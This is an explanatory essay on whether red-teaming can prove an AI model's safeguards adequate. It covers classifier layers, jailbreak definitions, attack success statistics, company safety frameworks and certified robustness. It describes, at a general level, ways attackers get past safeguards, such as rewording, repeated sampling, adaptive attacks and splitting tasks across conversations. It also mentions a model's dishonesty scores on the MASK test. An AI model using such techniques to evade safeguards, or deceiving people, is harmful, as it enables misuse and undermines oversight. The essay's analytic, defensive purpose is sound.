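# Can adversarial testing show that an AI model's safeguards are strong enough for release?

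## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the meanings of "margin"

Adversarial testing of AI safeguards means attacking a model's protections, with permission, to learn whether other people could get past them and misuse the model. The models are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Their skills can often be used for both good and harm. A model that can find the weak point in a hospital's network could help a technician repair it or a criminal extort the hospital. Developers therefore fit their strongest models with safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Before release, they have a red team of people or programs try to break those safeguards.

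Developers, governments and customers would all like an adversarial test to show that a model's safeguards are stronger than they need to be, and by how much. Engineers call this surplus a margin. The margin of a lifting cable is the weight it can bear minus the weight the crane will put on it. People also use the word for AI safeguards, but they use it for at least three different quantities, and a test that measures one can leave the others unknown.

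### One request and the layers it meets

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with most of the safeguards now in common use. The accompanying account of testing, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 goes only to vetted organisations, while Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra protection against misuse in hacking and biology. Suppose a Fable 5 user asks for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

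The request first goes through a classifier, a smaller automated system that looks for harmful content and blocks it. The classifier that screens all of Fable 5's traffic is a probe, which reads the model's internal activity as it processes the text. When the probe's score is high, the request goes on to a slower classifier, itself a language model, and the two scores together determine whether the request is blocked. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks also cover files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request for hacking help then passes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model with its own safeguards.

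The system uses two stages to reduce computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the design on which Anthropic modelled Fable 5's system. A probe adds almost nothing to computing costs, and many false alarms are acceptable because it only passes suspicious traffic to the second stage. In a month-long trial on live traffic to an earlier Claude model, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal.

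If the classifiers miss the ransomware request, the model may still decline it, because Anthropic also trains the model to refuse. If the model starts to comply, classifiers can still catch the answer as it is being written. Cunningham and colleagues found that it helps to judge the answer together with the question, since some harmful answers look harmless on their own.

Other layers work more slowly. A user who splits a job into twenty harmless-looking pieces over a week might pass the checks on each conversation, and only a search across conversations would reveal the pattern. Anthropic runs such searches after the fact. A developer that finds a pattern of misuse can ban the account, although a determined attacker may open another. Vetted access lets security professionals apply to use Opus models with fewer blocks, and Anthropic has a similar scheme for life scientists, so strict public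 safeguards frustrate fewer legitimate experts.

### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works on a single request or a small set of behaviours, so an attacker who needs help with ten different steps may have to find ten of them. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. Testers define "most" differently. Cunningham and colleagues mean a majority of the target requests, while FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a ranking of model safeguards by a non-profit research group, requires more than three quarters. A technique that worked on 60% of requests would be universal under the first definition but not the second, so a report of "no universal jailbreak" means little without its cut-off.

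Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also defines a milder grade, the minor jailbreak, which unlocks something the classifiers block only as a precaution. The company placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported up to the end of June in that class, a classification in which it has an obvious interest. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that within days of the launch a hacker announced a successful jailbreak and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. Two parties can agree on every word the model produced and still disagree about whether it was a real jailbreak if they define "harmful" differently.

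Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. The choice of denominator matters a great deal. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the company Reflection AI built a probe to detect hacking misuse of the company's model Beam. They then ran it on the successful attacks that an automated attacker called Shade had already made on Beam. Shade had succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts, and the probe would have reduced that to 0.56%. Counted by harmful behaviour, Shade had unlocked 77 of 88, and for 16 of the 88 (18%) at least one successful attack still escaped the probe. The 18% figure better reflects what a patient attacker could achieve, since they can keep trying until one attack works.

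Shade had adjusted its attacks to Beam but never received feedback from the probe. The attacks were therefore adaptive (designed or adjusted for the particular defence under test) against the model, but static (fixed in advance) against the probe. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge this serious limit. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested a probe that missed 8.58% of ordinary attack requests. When another model rewrote such requests to disguise them, the probe missed 42.46% at the same setting. Testers can mount even stronger attacks if they have grey-box access, meaning inside information that ordinary users lack, such as the classifier's verdicts or the wording of the policy behind it.

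### The classifier margin

A classifier produces a score, and developers choose the score at which blocking begins. Those who worry about missing harmful requests set that threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless. These deliberately blocked, probably harmless requests make up the classifier margin, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin".

Anthropic published the categories behind Fable 5's hacking classifiers. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of a water supply, help attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers should block all of them. High-risk dual use covers work that security professionals do every day but criminals also do, such as breaking into a system or writing code that exploits a flaw. Anthropic blocks this too, until it can better tell who is asking. Low-risk dual use tends to be defensive, such as finding flaws that other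 available tools can already find. Many of these requests should pass, but Anthropic still blocks a large fraction, and most of the margin lies in this category. The classifiers are not meant to block benign use, such as debugging, installing patches and reading security logs, but some of it still falls within the margin.

Alfano and colleagues tested their probe at two threshold settings on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless questions about security. The results show what a wider margin achieves. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

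| Blocking threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 676 of 1,000 | 324 | 15 of 750 |
| Lower | 787 of 1,000 | 213 | 43 of 750 |

Lowering the threshold caught 111 more harmful requests and flagged 28 more harmless ones, but the test set held more harmful requests than harmless ones, while real traffic is mostly harmless. If 100 out of 100,000 security questions were harmful, the lower threshold would, at the same rates, catch about 11 more of the harmful questions and block about 3,700 more of the harmless ones. That is more than 300 harmless questions blocked for each additional harmful one caught. Whether that is justified depends on what the 11 harmful questions could lead to.

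No experiment settles how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues wrote their choice into a formula. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, reasoning that real attacks are very rare. A false alarm on a harmless question that resembled an attack counted for less than a miss. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead put stopping attacks ahead of avoiding false alarms and made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at the company, acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that some benign requests would be blocked at first.

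A margin can also shrink without the developer changing how it weighs false alarms against missed harmful requests, because a better classifier makes fewer of both errors. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. For harmful and professional dual-use requests, the company reported only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger". It gave no miss rate, which is the figure outsiders would most need, because users can notice false alarms themselves but have no way to notice misses.

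### The effort margin and the risk margin

The effort margin is the gap between the effort a jailbreak requires and the effort real attackers are likely to make. Effort can mean time, money, computing power or skill. FAR.AI measured the required effort in dollars. With its toolkit, it cost $58 to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in the same way would cost more than $14,000. The margin in dollars is the cost of a jailbreak minus the attacker's budget. Against a person willing to spend $1,000, Grok 4.5 would fall short by $942, while the other two models would have a margin of at least $13,000. Against a criminal group willing to spend $100,000, none of the three has a demonstrated margin.

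The risk margin is the gap between the harm expected with safeguards in place and the most harm that somebody has judged acceptable. A release decision ultimately depends on this margin, which is also the hardest to estimate. In the *System Card*, Anthropic concludes that its protections make catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible". That sentence gives no figure for either the expected harm or the acceptable level, so readers can't tell how far apart they are. Some researchers do try to calculate expected harm.

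A single system can rate high on one of these quantities and low on another. Fable 5 had the widest classifier margin Anthropic had ever set, and so refused many harmless requests. Yet within a few hours of getting access, testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a jailbreak that drew answers to single hacking questions. About two days later they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer attack, though they could not reliably extract a complete one. The institute warned against using those times to compare Fable 5 with other models, and its testers are experts with tools that few criminals have. Even so, the wide margin, which blocked thousands of debugging requests, did not prevent a quick first jailbreak. The effort required also differed too much between a single answer and a whole attack for one figure to describe both.

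A system that blocks more traffic is not necessarily harder to break. Cunningham and colleagues compared an older classifier system with its replacement. The older system refused 0.073% of live traffic, and red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. The replacement refused 0.050%, and they found one in 198,000 attempts. The older system was very likely the weaker of the two, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because a single finding is too little to estimate a rate reliably.

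The risk margin can change even when the safeguards don't, because it depends on uplift, which is what a model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been grave. The same jailbreak today scores zero on the company's draft severity scale, since every scanner detects Log4Shell. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to the bypass that preceded Fable 5's suspension in June 2026, in which researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software flaws. In Anthropic's own testing, weaker models could find the same flaws. If that is right, the safeguard failed but the expected harm hardly rose. Expected harm can also rise without any change to the safeguards, because a jailbreak that took experts months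 to find takes the next attacker almost no effort once somebody posts it online.

Anyone asking whether testing can show that safeguards are "strong enough" must therefore specify which of the three margins they mean. The classifier margin is the easiest to establish before release, since a developer can run labelled requests through the system and count the errors, provided that later requests resemble the sample. For the effort margin, a red team that breaks in shows that the required effort is no greater than its own, but a failed attempt shows only that the team's methods and budget were not enough. Testing also can't show how much real attackers will be prepared to spend. The risk margin depends on all of this, as well as on the damage a successful attacker would do and a limit on acceptable harm, which somebody has to choose.

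## What company policies, official guidance and laws count as enough

Developers mostly choose that limit themselves, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Each one sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, what protection the company will then add, and who decides whether that protection is enough. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California and the European Union now require such documents or accept them as proof of compliance, so their exact wording has started to matter in law.

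### Four companies' tests

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on July 8. Among the dangers it covers are models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. The developer of such a model should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing it. Part of that argument is that jailbreaks are hard to use reliably and for long. The standard is higher for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons, which even well-funded teams should be unlikely to jailbreak reliably.

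Anthropic does not define "strong" or "significantly" numerically, but it does promise that its classifiers will stay at least as robust as its first generation of Constitutional Classifiers. A red team could check this by running the same attacks on both systems, but that would only compare the classifiers with an older product, which may not have been good enough itself. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If their case relies largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it.

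OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability must meet this test before release, and a "Critical" model must also meet it during development. Staff list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards for each, and set an "efficacy threshold" for every safeguard. A red team needs such thresholds, but the framework gives no values for them. It lists only the kinds of evidence that might count, such as how often red-teamers succeed with given resources and how quickly the company patches a new jailbreak. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, approved of the general direction but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

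OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides, and may do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026), Google DeepMind assesses models against "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose severe risks without further protection. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version adds lower, "tracked" levels that trigger a proportionate assessment earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) promises "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of its process. An internal body must approve a documented safety case before any broad release, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which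 tracks changes in company terms. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

xAI, the maker of Grok, went furthest towards a number. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), the company intended to build "adequate safeguards" and left the thresholds for a later version. By August 2025 it had one. xAI would accept a model for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries". *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes this criterion and calls xAI's thresholds "near-meaningless".

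That verdict is harsh, but the number does show less than it seems to, because it depends on which queries xAI includes and how hard the testers try to disguise them. Attackers can also reword a refused request. If each new wording had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, 20 wordings would produce at least one answer about 64% of the time. xAI (2026) has since replaced the August document, most recently with a framework effective June 30, 2026.

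### How the law uses these documents

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, and a company can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria for managing risk. They are expected to define what risk they would accept and to allow a safety margin when they compare a model with that definition, but they can choose the size of the margin.

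OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both the Code and Californian law, gives an idea of what this means in practice. OpenAI will release a model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", taking into account "appropriate safety margins". The framework's one example of a margin is to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold when OpenAI can't rule out that it has. This is a sensible precaution, but it only affects when OpenAI applies stronger safeguards, not how strong they are, so it differs from the classifier, effort and risk margins.

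OpenAI also uses a lower bar for harm in this document than in its *Preparedness Framework*, counting a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic likewise handles statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. A regulator would therefore not always read the companies' best-known policies first.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and it covers models that they use only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The penalty depends on what the company promised, and a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. It would be much easier to show that a developer broke a promise to withstand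 1,000 hours of expert red-teaming, for example if testers got past the safeguards after 900, than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, names New York's RAISE Act as another law based on company frameworks.

The table sets the main standards side by side. The xAI row shows the August 2025 criterion.

| Standard | Test, with any number | Who judges | If safeguards fall short |
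|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | These two decide; no automatic halt |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Chief executive or delegate, on internal advice | No release of High or Critical models |
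| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "Risk acceptability", argued in a safety case | Internal governance body | No broad release |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | xAI | The model misses xAI's criterion for release |
| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Risk within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins" | OpenAI | No release without further measures |
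| California, SB 53 | The company's own published framework | The state | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Setting the requirement before the test

The UK AI Security Institute can't issue fines, but it does publish guidance. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lays out five steps, and testing is the third.

The developer starts by stating what its safeguards must achieve. If a usage policy forbids malicious cyber attacks, for example, the matching requirement would be that safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out. The institute also recommends naming the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions about them. Without those details, a requirement to prevent all cyber attacks, taken literally, fails after a single successful attack. A developer might instead require that a lone criminal with $1,000 and a month to spare must not obtain working ransomware.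 A red team could test that requirement, which would also set the attacker's side of the effort margin.

Next the developer lists its safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop people who have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as account bans, are meant to keep attackers off the system. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time.

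The third step is to collect evidence, which can come from red-teaming the whole system or one component, fixed sets of harmful requests, or automated attacks. The institute wants outsiders either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. The fourth step is to plan repeat assessments, because a new jailbreak can invalidate a result that was sound at release. Finally, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a document justifying the claim that the safeguards meet the stated requirement and will continue to do so. The institute sees value in letting third parties criticise this document and in publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

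The institute sets no pass mark at any of these steps, and the developer still makes the final decision. A company could set a weak requirement and meet it easily, though critics could then point out that the requirement was weak. Stating a requirement also prevents the company from quietly lowering it after red-teamers break the safeguards, but only if someone outside the company saw the requirement before the results came in.

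### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI measured how much companies had committed to. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores so that companies could check them.

The ideal behind the criteria is more demanding than anything in the table above. A company should first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then set thresholds in pairs, one for danger (such as the share of weapon-making problems a model can solve) and one for control (such as how much expert effort a jailbreak must require). If the model exceeds the danger threshold, the safeguards must meet the control threshold, or the company pauses. The company must also use a risk model to explain why safeguards that meet the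 threshold would keep expected harm below the stated limit. A red team's result would then be direct evidence of whether the risk is within that limit.

The frameworks' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For risk treatment, which includes safeguards against misuse and evidence that they work, the median was 21%. A company that copied all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54% in that category. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

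The overall percentages deserve some caution. Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a terse framework would score badly. They acknowledge that their scoring was partly subjective, and the criteria came from earlier work led by one of the co-authors, Siméon Campos. Nuclear power also had decades of accidents to learn from. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all since issued new versions of their frameworks. The finding on risk tolerance is harder to dismiss, because without a limit on harm nobody can tell whether a risk margin exists.

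### Anthropic's changing standard

Anthropic, the top scorer, has changed its own standard considerably. Its first policy, from 2023, set out the protections that each level of capability required to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

That policy also included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to give warning before a growing model became dangerous, which Anthropic later dropped. In an October 2024 review, reproduced in its public log of versions, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. The company judged the risk to be minimal and amended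 the policy.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still had a fairly strict rule for release. Anthropic could release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. Otherwise, it first had to put the required safeguards in place and check that the model did not need stronger ones.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, dropped the earlier commitment to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now argues that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on, though it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The new version also turned the "strong argument" test into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it for the less advanced weapons threat but does not guarantee that it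 will.

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It still promises to delay in narrower cases, such as when it has a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one.

This gave readers more information but made it much harder for them to predict what Anthropic would do. A Risk Report can show that a safeguard is weak, whereas under the 2023 policy a weak enough safeguard was supposed to stop the release.

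### Flexible wording and its price

There is a good argument for leaving the wording loose. Attack techniques change within months, and a pass mark written for a chatbot that answers questions would be a poor fit for a model that can carry out a whole intrusion by itself. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the tests or protections that future models will need. What happened to its scaling buffer supports the point, since an exact-looking margin offers little protection if nobody can measure it. Even Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain.

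A developer can fit the standard for safeguards to its test results. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell whether this has happened. The *Preparedness Framework* had no standard for safeguards on Critical models, and it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company had specified one.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra might be Critical in hacking. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

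Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra the company's first Critical model. It said such a model's safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from attacking well-defended systems, and concluded that Astra's would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". As evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

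That is a large improvement, and the delays were, by OpenAI's account, expensive, so the company was constrained despite the loose wording. But OpenAI did not say what refusal rate Astra had to reach, so if the result had been 80%, nobody outside the company could have said whether Astra had failed. OpenAI also announced its conclusion while a new round of red-teaming was still under way.

A numerical limit is not enough if the company can reinterpret it. xAI's August 2025 framework also required models to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK, with no exception for programming models. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI then argued that the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, raised no serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant.

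One company's weaker safeguards can also lead another to relax its own. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so, publicly admit the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. Even with these serious conditions, the policy lets the least careful developer influence what others regard as sufficient. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

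Much of this conflict would disappear if companies separated changing a standard from applying it. A developer could still write a new requirement for every model as threats change, but give it to an outside reviewer before red-teaming begins. The developer could also revise the requirement after testing, but the reviewer would have both versions and could ask what reason there was for the change besides the test result.

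## What a finite test can prove about an attacker

Suppose a developer sets its requirement in advance, and a red team makes 1,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, all of which fail. This is encouraging, but safeguards that let through one attempt in 2,000 would produce the same result about 61% of the time. To interpret the test, the developer needs to know how high the attempts' true success rate could still be.

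### What 1,000 failures rule out

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.003. Any higher success rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 0.3%. In general, after n attempts with no successes, the bound is about 3/n.

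Attackers can repeat their attempts too. At a success rate of 0.3%, someone who makes 1,000 further attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once. The test has not ruled out safeguards this weak, though the true success rate may be far lower, or even zero.

The table shows the attacker's chance of at least one success if the true rate is exactly at the bound.

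| Failed test attempts | Upper bound on success rate | Attacker with 100 attempts | Attacker with 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 3% |

The attacker's chance at the bound depends only on the ratio of test attempts to attacker attempts. To hold it to 1%, testers need to make about 300 times as many independent attempts as the attacker will.

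Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that answered one such request in 100 would refuse all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so passing the test is good evidence against a failure rate that high. A model that answered one in 10,000 would pass 94.9% of the time. Passing is therefore almost no evidence against rare failures, which are the main worry with weapons.

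Real test attempts are also rarely independent. Testers often write many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Under Kaur's rough correction, with 25 variations per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 1,000 requests carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. The upper bound therefore rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

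The correction is far larger for skilled red-teamers, who adjust each attempt based on the last reply. Kaur counts a red-teamer's whole campaign as a single trial, however many prompts it contains. If five independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 45%.

### Attackers choose their attempts

These bounds apply only to an attacker who draws prompts from the same pool as the tester. Suppose one unusual style of request always gets past the safeguards but makes up only one in 100,000 of the tester's prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, but an attacker who has read about it on a forum will succeed on the first attempt. The tester's calculation is correct for the average failure rate across the pool, but the attacker has no reason to choose prompts from the pool at random. Kaur points out that without some assumption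 connecting the tester's prompts to the attacker's, a test with no failures places no upper limit on the attacker's success rate.

Small differences in wording can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Grok-3 rewrite 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the open model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully. With the worst of the 25 rewrites, the chance was 19%.

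Attackers can also use a longer conversation instead of a single message. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that act on the user's input, found that results for single messages did not predict results for longer conversations in any of the six models tested. A developer that tests only single messages therefore can't assume that its results apply to longer conversations.

### How success grows with repetition

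Attackers who can't find a clever wording that gets past the safeguards can repeat the same request, because a language model's output is partly random. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Angell and colleagues measured this effect on 313 harmful questions, without using any jailbreak. For the open model Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% of the questions drew a harmful answer when the model answered each one once, choosing the likeliest word at every step. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, 74.0% had drawn at least one. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The exact percentages are uncertain because an automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes matter over so many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of questions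 at least once, even if every answer were harmless.

Putting the average success rate into the formula gives the wrong answer when some requests are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time for half of a set of harmful requests and 0.1% of the time for the other half. The average is about 5%, so the formula predicts that 50 attempts at each request will unlock 92% of the set. They would actually unlock nearly all of the easy half but only about 5% of the hard half, or 52% overall. Unlocking nearly all of the hard half would take thousands of attempts at each request.

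This mixture of easy and hard cases explains a pattern several research groups have seen. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that the share of problems a model solves at least once often follows a power law in the number of attempts, though some models departed from it. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied the same pattern in jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. If S is the average success rate after k attempts, then −log S is roughly a × k^(−b), where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the attack. Once most requests have been unlocked, −log S is close to the share of requests that have not been. With b = 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve that share.

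Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears only if the set contains enough very hard requests, in the right proportions. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails still shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. An older Llama model had no such hard requests. Attackers got it to comply with every request within their allotted attempts, and the success rate rose faster than any power law.

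Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that a clean power law exists. In experiments on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent b rose as the number of attempts grew. If that is right, a developer who fits a fixed exponent to a short test will underestimate how many requests a persistent attacker can get the model to answer. Biroli's own five-parameter statistical model used data from up to 100 variations of each request to predict results at 10,000. It covers only attacks that make random, independent changes, not those that learn from each reply.

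### Forecasting failures that a test did not find

A developer can learn more from a failed attempt by estimating how close it came to succeeding. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so. They plotted a transformed version of the ten highest probabilities against how rare such prompts were in the sample. The points lay close to a straight line, which the researchers extended to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

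The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 prompts was to produce harmful output, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability in 86% of cases. Across all their settings the figure was 72%, and the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of full answers would have taken too much computation.

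Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the unaltered model would need. They altered the model's internal activity to make it more likely to comply, sampled its answers, and weighted each one to correct for the alteration. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

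Such forecasts work if the future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and the test includes enough near misses to reveal the trend. Jones and colleagues met the first condition by drawing both sets from one prompt generator and assuming that attackers do not adapt. They forecast results for sets at most 1,000 times the size of the test. A service that handles a billion requests after a test of 1,000 would need a forecast for a set a million times the size of the test.

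A forecast can also be too pessimistic. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes that an attacker gets n attempts, but a developer may prevent that by banning accounts after a few suspicious requests. However, if the attacker invents a new kind of jailbreak, the old trend line does not apply.

### Guarantees against every small change

Some defences are backed by a mathematical proof rather than a sample of attacks. Researchers call this certified robustness, and the best-known method is randomised smoothing, which they developed for image classifiers. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each one, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. A small change to the original image barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can shift the label counts only slightly.

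If one label wins clearly enough, the defender can calculate a distance within which no change to the image would alter the result. For a label that would win on 99% of all possible noisy copies, that distance is about 2.3 times the standard deviation of the noise. The guarantee covers every change within that distance, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, and no amount of red-teaming can establish it.

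This scheme does not suit text well because, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes, the usual noise is not well defined for words. For example, 0.1 cannot be added to a word. A defence called SmoothLLM instead changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a formal guarantee based on the probability α that each altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The defence works whenever at least half of the N copies fail, so with α = 0.8 and N = 11, it works 98.8% of the time.

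α is hard to know. SmoothLLM's proof assumes that an attack stops working as soon as k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds in practice, because attacks lose strength gradually as more characters change. It uses a weaker assumption that leaves a small chance that the attack still works, and estimates that chance from data on known attacks. The new certificate is more realistic, but a different kind of attack could have a different chance of still working.

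The most important limitation is that the certificate covers prompts that differ by a few characters, whether or not they mean the same thing. Changing "now" to "not" alters one letter and can reverse the meaning of an instruction. An attacker can also translate a request, put it in a story or spread it over a conversation, which may change every character but keep the meaning. A guarantee for all prompts within ten characters of a known attack would therefore leave out most ways of asking for the same thing.

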